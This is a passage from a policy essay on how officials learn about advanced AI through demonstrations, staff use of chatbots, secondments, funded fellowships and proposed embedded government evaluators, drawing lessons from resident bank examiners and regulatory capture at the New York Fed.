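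The joint statement gives no date for releasing the December methods. Officials could reasonably ask for one, tied to when the most important systems have switched. Until the methods are released, officials share a secret with the two companies and have helped decide what the public hears about it, so they will find it awkward to criticise the announcement.

The case for early warning is weaker when the developer wants something in return. Altman's July presentation was partly a warning about what was coming, but he also wanted quick approval for the model he was describing. The case is weaker still when the audience can't test what it hears. A senator who is told that a new model will transform work has only a few aides to consult, and no equivalent of the NSA's cryptographers.

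### ChatGPT in congressional offices

Staff who learn about AI by using it have an advantage over guests at a demonstration. An aide with her own subscription chooses the tasks, sees the failures and can repeat a request ten times, though only with products that developers have released.

OpenAI had an early start in Congress. In 2023 the House distributed 40 ChatGPT Plus licences to staff from both parties, for research and evaluation only. Gizmodo's *What Is Congress’s Favorite AI Tool?* reports that OpenAI also worked with the nonpartisan Congressional Management Foundation to train senior House and Senate staff. Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, which trains congressional staff, recalled that "ChatGPT was almost synonymous with AI" in those years.

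The U.S. House of Representatives publishes its offices' spending in its *Statement of Disbursements*, so this kind of contact is better documented than executive meetings are. CNBC analysed the records for the year to the end of March 2026 and found that House offices spent $100,580 on ChatGPT and $13,160 on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *Congress hasn’t written AI’s rules yet*. ChatGPT appeared in the records of at least 71 members' offices, or about one in six.

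POPVOX separately counted $156,693 of spending on AI tools over five quarters, of which 72 per cent went to OpenAI. This share is lower than CNBC's 88 per cent mainly because POPVOX also counted transcription and editing tools. OpenAI's share of spending on ChatGPT and Claude alone is 89 per cent. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, at $70,985.

These are small sums. OpenAI spent about $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, roughly ten times what House offices paid for ChatGPT in a year. The spending records also leave out free accounts and most software that includes AI as one feature. POPVOX notes that the House is distributing about 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which does not appear by name in the records. ChatGPT's lead among staff may be much smaller than its lead in recorded spending.

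In the Senate, an office's choice of AI supplier depends partly on what the institution approves. In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, and FedScoop reported that each employee could have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The Next Web reports that the Senate bars Claude for official use. These decisions affect which company's product an aide thinks of when a bill refers to AI.

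Familiarity with an AI tool could make staff more sympathetic to its supplier, but the spending figures don't show this. Democratic members' offices spent $54,165 on identifiable AI tools and Republican offices $15,782, although Democrats have more often called for tighter rules. Daily use may even make people more critical, since they see the mistakes. But Democrats might want even stricter rules if they used the tools less. Spending records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

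The larger risk may be that an aide mistakes one product for the whole technology. That risk depends partly on who runs the training, because a supplier has little reason to spend an hour on what its product does badly. In an interview with AEI, a think tank, someone who trains congressional staff described showing them the approved models side by side so they can see that each one answers differently.

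Some members of Congress treat the product as an adviser. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, described Senator Tommy Tuberville asking ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama, which he compared to sitting down with an expert. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that a House policy adopted in September 2024 generally keeps AI out of major decisions. But the Post found that offices mostly decide for themselves how to use AI, and nobody it asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining a staff member for breaking the rules.

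Chatbots are also a poor guide to the systems that worry legislators most. In *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that Senate offices could use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. An aide who uses ChatGPT to summarise bills may think the fears about AI are exaggerated, because nothing she uses could break into a company's network. To see a system that could, she will probably have to ask its developer for a demonstration.

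## Secondments, funded fellows and evaluators inside companies

Officials who see advanced AI systems only in developers' demonstrations depend on what the developers show them. They would need less help if they had built or tested such systems themselves, but few people in government have, so governments hire experts or borrow them from companies, universities and think tanks. A borrowed expert may stay for a year, which allows far more time to teach officials, and to influence them, than a tour or briefing does.

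The table sorts the main arrangements by direction, by who pays and by where the person expects to work next.

| Arrangement | Direction | Who pays | Next job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee on loan to a department | Company or think tank to government | Often the lender | Back with the lender |
| Funded fellow | Usually university to government | A company, a charity or the government | Back with her own employer |
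| Executive with a part-time public role | Both at once | Mainly the company | The same company |
| Former lab employee at a public testing body | Industry to government | The government | Open |
| Government evaluator stationed in a company (proposed) | Government to company | The government | Open |

### Staff on loan in Britain

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has borrowed staff from several organisations with an interest in AI policy. The news site openDemocracy (2026) reported that Faculty, a British AI consultancy, sent a mid-level employee there for four months from October 2024. The next month the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, sent a senior policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, and paid for his 11-month secondment. According to his LinkedIn page, he advised on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's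 strategy for adopting AI, and gave "strategic steer" on its priorities.

The department gained people who knew the field. The organisations that lent them could expect them to return knowing how the department worked and what it planned to do. Since Labour took office in July 2024, Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both came from other departments, and openDemocracy does not show that the secondee was involved in either. But outsiders cannot check whether the secondee was involved, because the government declined to describe the secondee's work.

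Faculty had also lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week during the 2024 election campaign. Kyle went on to run DSIT. Labour had to declare the loan as a donation, which it valued at £36,000, but the public does not know what the company's four months inside the department involved.

Laura Gilbert's case is more complicated. She created the government's Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for public services. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes the Tony Blair Institute hiring a senior official and lending her straight back to her old job. Gilbert says she returned for a short time to hand over to an interim replacement, on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, which Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, set up. OpenUK's speaker profile, *Dr Laura Gilbert*,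 lists her at the Ellison Institute, on loan one day a week to the Tony Blair Institute and another to DSIT.

Britain's rules for departing officials do not fit someone who comes straight back. They can include a ban on lobbying, meaning communicating with government to influence a decision in the new employer's interest. Conditions the UK government published for an official joining the Tony Blair Institute still allow contact related to the institute's work "on matters aligned with government policy". The ban is designed for former officials outside government, but a secondee who has returned works inside it, and influencing decisions may be her job.

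Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, told openDemocracy that such staff know how to do "Big Tech's bidding". A government spokesperson replied that ministers made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees. The government's case is strong for Gilbert's handover, since she had built the team and knew it better than anyone. It is weaker for Westgarth, because the government can get policy advice from many people and the institute that paid him had its own views on what the plan should achieve.

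### Meta's fellows

A company can also pay for people who don't work for it. The British government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* (July 2025) announced a 12-month Open-Source AI Fellowship, with $1 million from Meta. Meta gave the money to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, which recruits the fellows and places them in the Incubator for AI. The institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* offered to reimburse salaries of up to £85,000. Applicants had to have a job with a UK organisation that would continue after the fellowship.

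These terms weaken the usual worries about loyalty and careers. One of the fellows, Shan Luo, teaches robotics at King's College London and has a university post to return to. The government also promised to publish the tools the fellows build, so that anyone, including Meta's competitors, could examine and use them. According to TechInformed, the projects the fellows took on when they started in January 2026 included road repairs, which have little to do with regulating Meta.

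Meta influences the choice of technology. The fellows work with open-source models, and the announcement gave Meta's Llama as its example. Meta (2025) argued that open models free a government from depending on "closed systems from overseas companies". Meta is also an overseas company, but the argument has merit because a government that has a model's weights can run it on its own computers. The argument also excludes most of Meta's main rivals. A department that relied only on these fellows would learn a lot about what open models can do but little about whether a closed model would do the job better. DSIT did not rely only on them, since it was also planning a trial with Anthropic of an assistant for the government's website.

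### Philanthropies with views on AI risk

In the United States, critics have objected most to money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between 2019 and 2021, it gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), almost all of the center's funding.

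The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) follows two people from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology into the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, the center's founding director, became a senior adviser in 2021. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who had run the center's work on AI and cybersecurity, through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and similar bodies. Buchanan worked on AI policy and helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

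Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Senator Ted Cruz had written to federal agencies in 2024 about "reasonable concerns that these influential AI fellows are shaping federal policy" for their funders' benefit. He accused large AI companies of using such staff to hold back competitors.

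Buchanan replied that he had followed the law and the ethics rules, that he "answered only to President Biden" and the president's senior staff, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents help his case on one point, because they show that taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his work. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

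The evidence that Moskovitz's investment shaped the policy is weak. Anthropic's letter came after Buchanan had left government, and people with no stake in any AI company also supported the controls on national security grounds. As the Examiner acknowledges, donors often fund people who already agree with them.

A philanthropy's grants can influence policy without changing anyone's mind. They increase the number of qualified people who hold a particular view, and those people then recruit colleagues they know. An administration that staffs its AI team from one research center will hear a narrower range of opinion than one that recruits widely, even if every recruit is honest and independent. The public benefits if the funder is right about the risks, but if it is wrong, fewer officials will notice.

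In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic does well, but his charity does. The dispute has also spread to the organisations that test AI models for developers and governments. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. Many people in the movement see advanced AI as a grave danger.

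### Executives with two jobs

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, a rank that career officers usually take more than a decade to reach. The recruits were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who would help it adopt technology quickly.

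Three more tech executives joined the U.S. Army's Executive Innovation Corps in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. Another, Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group, argued in the Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) that people with relevant experience "have a duty to offer their service".

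The members must serve at least 112 hours a year, about 14 working days, and can do so remotely. They have advised on munitions supply chains, industrial investment and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technologies, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The Army gets advice from people it would struggle to hire full time. The executives keep their company jobs throughout and may learn what the Army wants to buy before their competitors do.

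The Army requires financial disclosure, annual ethics training and a legal review of each assignment. Its spokesman has said that recusal is mandatory in "any matter affecting the financial interests of members". Yet Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the first four members would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department. Both statements could be true if the Army's rule covers what members do as officers but lets them deal with the department for their companies.

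Even the Army's own version is hard to apply to Sankar, who reportedly holds more than $200 million in Palantir stock and options. Palantir has an $823 million Army intelligence contract, and the Pentagon recently chose it to provide its main AI platform. If Sankar stood aside from everything that could affect Palantir, he would miss much of the AI work the Army wanted him for. The watchdog group Democracy Defenders Fund has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. An Army spokesman told Business Insider that there was "plenty of precedent" for such programmes, according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*.

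David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, had interests in far more companies. US law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but an agency can waive the ban if it judges the interest too small to affect the official's integrity. Security Careers Help, a careers website, reports that waivers let Sacks keep more than 400 investments in AI-related firms while he shaped federal policy, and that ethics experts called the waivers a sham. The site also reports that US Tech Force, a federal scheme, brings in engineering managers from technology companies. The managers keep their shares, and the companies hope to recruit people who have completed the scheme.

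Matt Clifford, an investor who advised the British prime minister on AI, had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. His company had stakes in at least eight members of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that Google helps to fund. The coalition supported a plan to exempt AI developers from parts of copyright law and met ministers about once a month.

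Recusal works well for an official who owns shares in one company and deals with hundreds, but it cannot work for an official with hundreds of AI investments, because almost any decision about AI will affect some of them. That official must either stand aside from the whole subject or take part despite the conflict. Wide holdings remove the incentive to favour one firm, but they leave an incentive to favour the industry.

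In September 2026 Anthropic hired Clifford for a global lobbying role while he was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research, much of it related to AI. He planned to remain chair and stand aside only from ARIA business that involved Anthropic. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA's choices about which AI research to fund can affect Anthropic even when the company is not discussed, for example if ARIA backs a different approach to building AI.

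Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked the business secretary in a letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), what safeguards had been agreed and how the department had assessed the conflict. He also asked whether the government would publish its assessment, since Anthropic had told the media about an "arrangement" that Parliament had not seen.

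None of this shows that Clifford favoured Anthropic while he advised the government. He said he joined because the company took seriously the belief that people want a say in how AI is used. An opinion article in openDemocracy called his words hollow and described the movement of public figures to AI companies as a soft form of corruption. Such moves may most affect officials still in post, who can see that a developer might one day offer them a job and may be reluctant to offend it.

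### Former lab staff in public testing bodies

A government can avoid many of these problems by hiring people outright. AISI's research leaders include former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of safety at the body that is now CAISI; he had previously led research on aligning language models at OpenAI. The public pays these employees' salaries, and unlike secondees they have no company job to return to.

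However, they may still have friends at the company, hold shares in it or hope to return. US officials are banned from working on matters that affect their own finances, including through shares in a former employer, and British civil servants must declare shareholdings that their work could affect. Neither rule covers friendships or hopes of returning. Wei and colleagues recommend raising regulators' pay and improving their working conditions to make a government career more attractive, and training ethics offices to deal with AI.

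Some of AISI's staff came from the labs, but its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked on Brexit and the pandemic response and had been a senior official in the prime minister's office. Technical staff could therefore decide how to test a model while someone with no career in AI ran the organisation. Testing was not entirely separate from promotion, however. In August 2025 Ilott became interim director general for AI, a post that covers both the security institute and "AI opportunities", according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

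### The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, proposed sending public employees into AI companies to watch them, which none of these arrangements does. They published an outline of their bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

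The draft would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Testing before internal use is the largest change from current practice, because outsiders know least about the models that only a company's employees use.

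The evaluators would work for the government rather than the companies. Two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations instead. A confidential draft that Anthropic has promoted in Congress would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

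A ban on payment by results stops a developer from withholding a fee after a bad report. Unless the law also controls who chooses the evaluator, a developer could still hire a different one next time, which would give evaluators who want repeat business a reason to please the company. Government evaluators would not have that incentive. But company-paid auditors are likely to be in place first, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

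Paying evaluators from public funds would not guarantee their independence. An evaluator who spent two years at one developer would learn far more about how its models behave than any briefing could convey. She would also get to know its engineers as colleagues, and the company might offer her a much better-paid job. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, promises strong government oversight but does not mention how long evaluators would stay at one company or whether they could go on to work there. Bank regulators have placed examiners inside large banks for decades and have had to deal with both problems.

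Evaluators could also come under pressure from the government itself. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. If an administration wanted American models on the market quickly, an evaluator who answered to the White House might hesitate to delay one. CAISSI would also need far more money. If each evaluator cost $250,000 a year, its present budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people and nothing else. Beyer has said the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

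### Does experience free officials from briefings?

The best argument for exchanges, and a strong one, is that an official who has built or tested models depends less on what developers tell her. Someone who has run capability tests knows that a model may succeed at a task once and fail nine times, and that its score depends on how much computing power it had. She will ask about the failure rate and the computing power before she believes a demonstration. If she has access to the model, she can repeat the test herself.

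Hands-on work inside government can also produce useful tools. The Incubator for AI built Caddy, an assistant for call-centre staff, with the charity Citizens Advice. The government reported that in early tests on 1,000 calls Caddy could halve response times, and that staff could use 80 per cent of its answers without changes. Unlike figures in a supplier's sales pitch, these came from tests by a government team, and the government also published the tool so that others could try it.

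But this argument applies to people who work on models, and hardly at all to a secondee who gives strategic advice on an action plan, because that advice doesn't make the department any better at checking what a company tells it. Building a call-centre tool is also poor preparation for judging whether an unreleased model could break into a bank's computer systems. Officials need experience of testing the most capable models to make that judgement, and few people have gained it outside the developers and bodies such as AISI.

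Experience also goes out of date quickly. The cyber tasks models can complete are getting longer so fast that someone who left a developer two years ago may misjudge what its newest models can do. She still knows which questions to ask, and that probably stays useful for longer than knowledge of any one model.

Technical skill is less useful for correcting a shared outlook. A former lab employee may be very good at spotting misleading test results but still accept without question her old colleagues' view of which risks deserve testing. An economist or a trade unionist with no technical training might be quicker to ask how the same model would affect people's jobs.

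A department keeps the benefit only if its permanent staff learn from the visitor. Meta's fellows return to their employers after a year, and unless someone in the department has worked closely with them, officials will then depend on outsiders again. Detachment 201's executives are more senior than any of the fellows, but an adviser who serves 14 days a year has little time to teach Army staff to test a model on their own.

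## Bank supervisors stationed inside the firms they oversee

In the United States, a large bank's main regulator usually keeps a team of its own employees, called resident examiners, in the bank's offices. The SAFE AI Act would station evaluators inside AI companies in a similar way. Resident examiners see the same bankers every working day, and researchers and journalists have studied how this affects both the examiners and the banks.

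### How resident examination worked

Bank regulators write rules on matters such as how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank must hold. Supervisors check whether each bank follows the rules and is run safely. They can't judge safety from the accounts alone, so they also talk to staff and read internal papers to gather what economists call soft information, such as whether managers understand the loans they are making.

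Before the 2007–2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the US central bank that oversees Wall Street, kept examiners called relationship managers inside each large bank. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, these managers called in a risk specialist from outside when a subject needed a detailed review. Banks must by law give the New York Fed any information it asks for. The Fed keeps its findings secret because news of a problem could make customers rush to withdraw their money. It tries to move examiners every few years so they don't grow too close to one bank.

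In 1997 the New York Fed hired David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to review its examinations. He advised examiners to get closer to the banks by spending more time learning how banks made their money and by monitoring them continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. Beim (2014) told the Senate that his review significantly affected how examiners worked.

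### "I'm one of you"

Kwak argues that in the two decades before the crisis, the federal agencies largely adopted the banks' view of what was good for the public. The Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection law against non-bank mortgage lenders owned by banking groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with their own models. In return it gained new powers to oversee them, which it hardly used. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most of those that weren't form letters opposed the proposal, but it kept the core of it.

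Stationing examiners inside banks doesn't explain these decisions, because senior officials at the agencies' headquarters made them. The policies show that many officials shared the industry's outlook, including some who did not work in a bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision's treatment of IndyMac, a mortgage lender, is closer to everyday supervision. The office let IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that the lender looked healthier than it was and avoided further restrictions.

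Kwak's best-known example of the outlook dates from 2010, when staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive who had flown in from another office introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the visiting team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for the institution's regular regulator. Kwak attributes the remark to placing examiners on site. The speaker may only have meant "I work in this building", and Kwak doesn't name the agency or the institution, so nobody can check. But a regulator who divided the room into insiders and visitors from Washington, and counted themselves among the insiders, was identifying with a group in the way Kwak's theory describes.

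### What David Beim found in 2009

After the crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. Beim worked with eight senior staff and interviewed dozens of employees. He could ask anyone anything, as long as the results stayed secret.

Beim's report described supervisors who showed "excessive deference to banks" and so were slower to find problems and follow them up. Some examiners told him that relationship managers controlled access to their banks. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

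Much of what Beim found concerned the supervisors' own organisation rather than friendship between examiners and bankers. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers insisted on consensus, which weakened findings as they passed up the hierarchy. Resident examination had alerted supervisors to risk building up before the crisis, and they gave long presentations about it, but the organisation failed to act. Beim told ProPublica that none of the meetings ended with anyone proposing what to do.

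The report records what staff thought just after the crisis, when many had reason to blame colleagues. It does not compare the New York Fed with an agency that kept its examiners out of banks. But the staff who criticised the Fed had no obvious reason to exaggerate for the public, since nobody expected the public to read the report. It came out in 2011 only because a commission investigating the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents, and almost no one noticed.

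Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would challenge orthodoxy, and to rate employees on their willingness to contradict their managers. The bank was already hiring on a scale it had never attempted. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) put the increase in supervision staff at 18.2 per cent. Many recruits came from the industry, and the memorandum warned that they could take time to develop "a supervisory perspective".

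The New York Fed had learned that its staff deferred to banks, and in 2011 it also responded by putting more of them inside banks. Risk specialists moved in permanently and ran their own examinations, so relationship managers, renamed business-line specialists, no longer controlled the process. The risk specialists had their own managers elsewhere but also answered to the senior Fed official in the bank. The New York Fed did not settle who had the last word when risk specialists and business-line specialists disagreed.

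### Seven months at Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, was one of the new specialists. She joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs on 31 October 2011. Worried by what she saw, she bought a recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* and the radio programme This American Life made parts of the recordings public in September 2014.

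One series of recordings concerns a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. European regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, and Santander could reduce the amount it needed by passing shares in its Brazilian business to Goldman, which would return them after a few years. Goldman emailed the Fed team about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012 and completed it that Sunday. Michael Silva, who led the team, told his staff that Goldman's fee was $40 million. He thought the deal was "legal but shady", since it made Santander look healthier than it might be.

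Silva wanted to press Goldman, but the New York Fed's general counsel "reined me in", he told Segarra, because the lawyer did not want the Fed to claim powers it lacked. Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain the Fed's agreement. A Goldman executive said the clause existed only for the firm's benefit, and the examiners did not pursue it. Afterwards one of them worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from telling the Fed about such deals in future. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not oblige Goldman to do anything, but the recordings don't show whether the team sent it.

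The examiner's worry is hard to justify for a supervisor with a legal right to information, but it isn't foolish. A bank must answer the Fed's questions, but the Fed has to know enough to ask them, and Goldman had raised this deal itself. AI officials have more reason to worry, because developers' cooperation with them is mostly voluntary.

Segarra's dismissal followed a different dispute. She had spent nearly seven months examining how Goldman handled conflicts of interest and concluded that it had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. The bank's executive in charge of conflicts had told her that Goldman had no definition of a conflict of interest. Her fellow specialists at other banks agreed with her conclusion at a meeting in April, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there. Then a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on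 conflicts. ProPublica consulted two compliance experts, both former examiners, who said the code fell short of the guidance.

Silva spent a 40-minute meeting trying to persuade Segarra to change her finding. He wanted to tell Goldman that it had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, but said she would accept it if her superiors overruled her after she had submitted her conclusion. Silva dismissed her a week later. Both wordings would have criticised Goldman, so they were closer than the quarrel suggests. But Beim had warned that the search for consensus softened findings in this way.

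The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, and on the tapes she does interrupt people. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, so no court decided who was right.

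According to ProPublica, the broadcast led senators to call for hearings and Goldman to restrict its employees' trading in individual stocks and bonds. The Federal Reserve announced a review of whether examiners' views reached its senior officials. The opening statement at the November 2014 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*) suggested that the New York Fed had gone back to "business as usual". Dudley told the senators that supervision was stronger than ever.

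The tapes are unusually direct evidence of how supervisors talk, but Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. The tapes also don't show a simple split between resident staff who give way and a headquarters that stands firm. Silva worked inside Goldman and wanted to be tougher over Santander than the general counsel did. Segarra worked inside Goldman too, and nobody accused her of being soft on it. Silva attributed his outlook to fear, since he had been at the New York Fed during the worst days of 2008, when the crisis made him physically sick. He told his team that he might be "too close to that moment" and invited them to push back.

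### Do supervisors who identify with banks do worse work?

In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) looked for the same problem by sending an anonymous questionnaire to staff at the two Dutch financial supervisors, the central bank and the markets authority. They analysed 254 replies. About half of Dutch supervisors had come from the financial industry.

The survey measured identification with the financial sector by how far supervisors agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more. Among supervisors who identified equally strongly with their profession and their employer, those who identified more with finance rated their own performance lower. The effect was modest. A supervisor whose identification with finance was one standard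 deviation above average, which is higher than about five-sixths of colleagues, rated their performance about a sixth of a standard deviation lower than a supervisor with average identification.

A strong professional identity seemed to protect supervisors. Among those who said the job was an important part of who they were, identifying with finance made no measurable difference to performance. Veltrop and de Haan recommend training courses and professional associations to strengthen that identity. The average supervisor in the survey already identified more with the profession (4.5 out of 7) than with finance (3.2).

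The study's weak point is its measure of performance. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, managers' actual ratings could not be used, so supervisors reported how they thought their bosses would rate them. The questions covered matters such as completing assigned duties, but not leniency towards banks. In an agency whose managers defer to banks, deferential supervisors would expect good ratings and awkward ones bad ratings. Segarra's managers dismissed her over her performance. In the raw figures, performance and identification with finance were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and the link appeared only after adjustment for the other loyalties.

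*Beyond the revolving door* (Young, Marple and Heilman, 2017) mapped ties between people and organisations, such as having worked for the same firm, to measure how socially close 3,509 organisations were to the SEC between 1995 and 2014. It tested whether well-connected organisations lobby more because they expect a better hearing, or less because they already get what they want. Organisations closer to the SEC lobbied more often, even after the study controlled for their size and other characteristics.

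This suggests that organisations consider connections worth using, or that lobbying creates connections. The study measured lobbying and not its results, so it doesn't show that the SEC gave well-connected organisations what they asked for. The sample also covers only organisations that lobbied the SEC at least once. In addition, the SEC supervises markets rather than stationing examiners inside banks.

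Staff move in both directions between banks and their supervisors. Kwak counts 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) describe a "remarkable flow of workers" at all levels, citing research by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi and by Shive and Forster. They say researchers have concentrated on supervisors who want jobs in banks and largely neglected bankers who become supervisors. The Dutch survey covers only bankers who became supervisors, and found that they keep some attachment to their old industry. It can't show whether a supervisor who hopes to join a bank treats it leniently.

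### What happens when supervisors move further away

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that banks behaved worse after their supervisors left, which suggests that closeness does not mainly do harm. The OCC supervises most national banks from more than 60 field offices. The study used old internal telephone directories to trace where these offices were between 1984 and 2014, then compared banks whose office had closed with other banks in the same metropolitan area at the same time.

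*Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that after a closure, a bank's ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7 per cent relative to its neighbours, and the bank raised its dividends by 10 per cent more. The ratio therefore fell at least partly because banks paid cash out to shareholders. This left them with less to absorb future losses, and they were more likely to fail two to three years later.

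Several checks support a causal reading. The OCC usually closed a small office because the larger one next to it was losing business, not because the banks the small office supervised were in trouble. Gopalan and colleagues reported in a 2017 presentation that banks became safer when an office opened nearby, and that closures had no effect on local banks with state charters. They also found a larger effect where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor, although in their strictest comparison this held for only one of the two size groups of banks they examined.

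The closures mattered even though the OCC's headquarters could see every bank's capital ratio in regular reports throughout. This is apparently because local supervisors influence the confidential rating the agency gives each bank and often make banks hold more capital than the rules require. Remote officials with the same figures were less effective at this.

A more extreme case began in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1983. The city was home to the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly lent money for homes. The thrifts had recently been allowed to make riskier property loans. According to *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), officials in Washington ordered the body to move to Dallas as fast as possible, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field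 supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts in five states between them.

Over roughly the next two years, thrifts in those states raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points relative to thrifts elsewhere under identical federal rules. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their capital. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did nothing similar, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that the thrifts failed more often and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent ones.

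In 1986 the thrift regulator brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks (Kandrac and Schlusche). According to an earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), the extra risk-taking stopped after they arrived. The visiting staff had no local friendships and did not live among the thrifts' managers. Supervisors therefore don't always need long relationships to have an effect, although the start of the wider savings and loan crisis may also have made thrifts more cautious.

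More attention also helps where supervision is already heavy. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more supervisory attention because of their rank, with similar banks elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans and coped better with industry downturns, but grew as fast and were just as profitable.

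### Why closeness can help and harm at once

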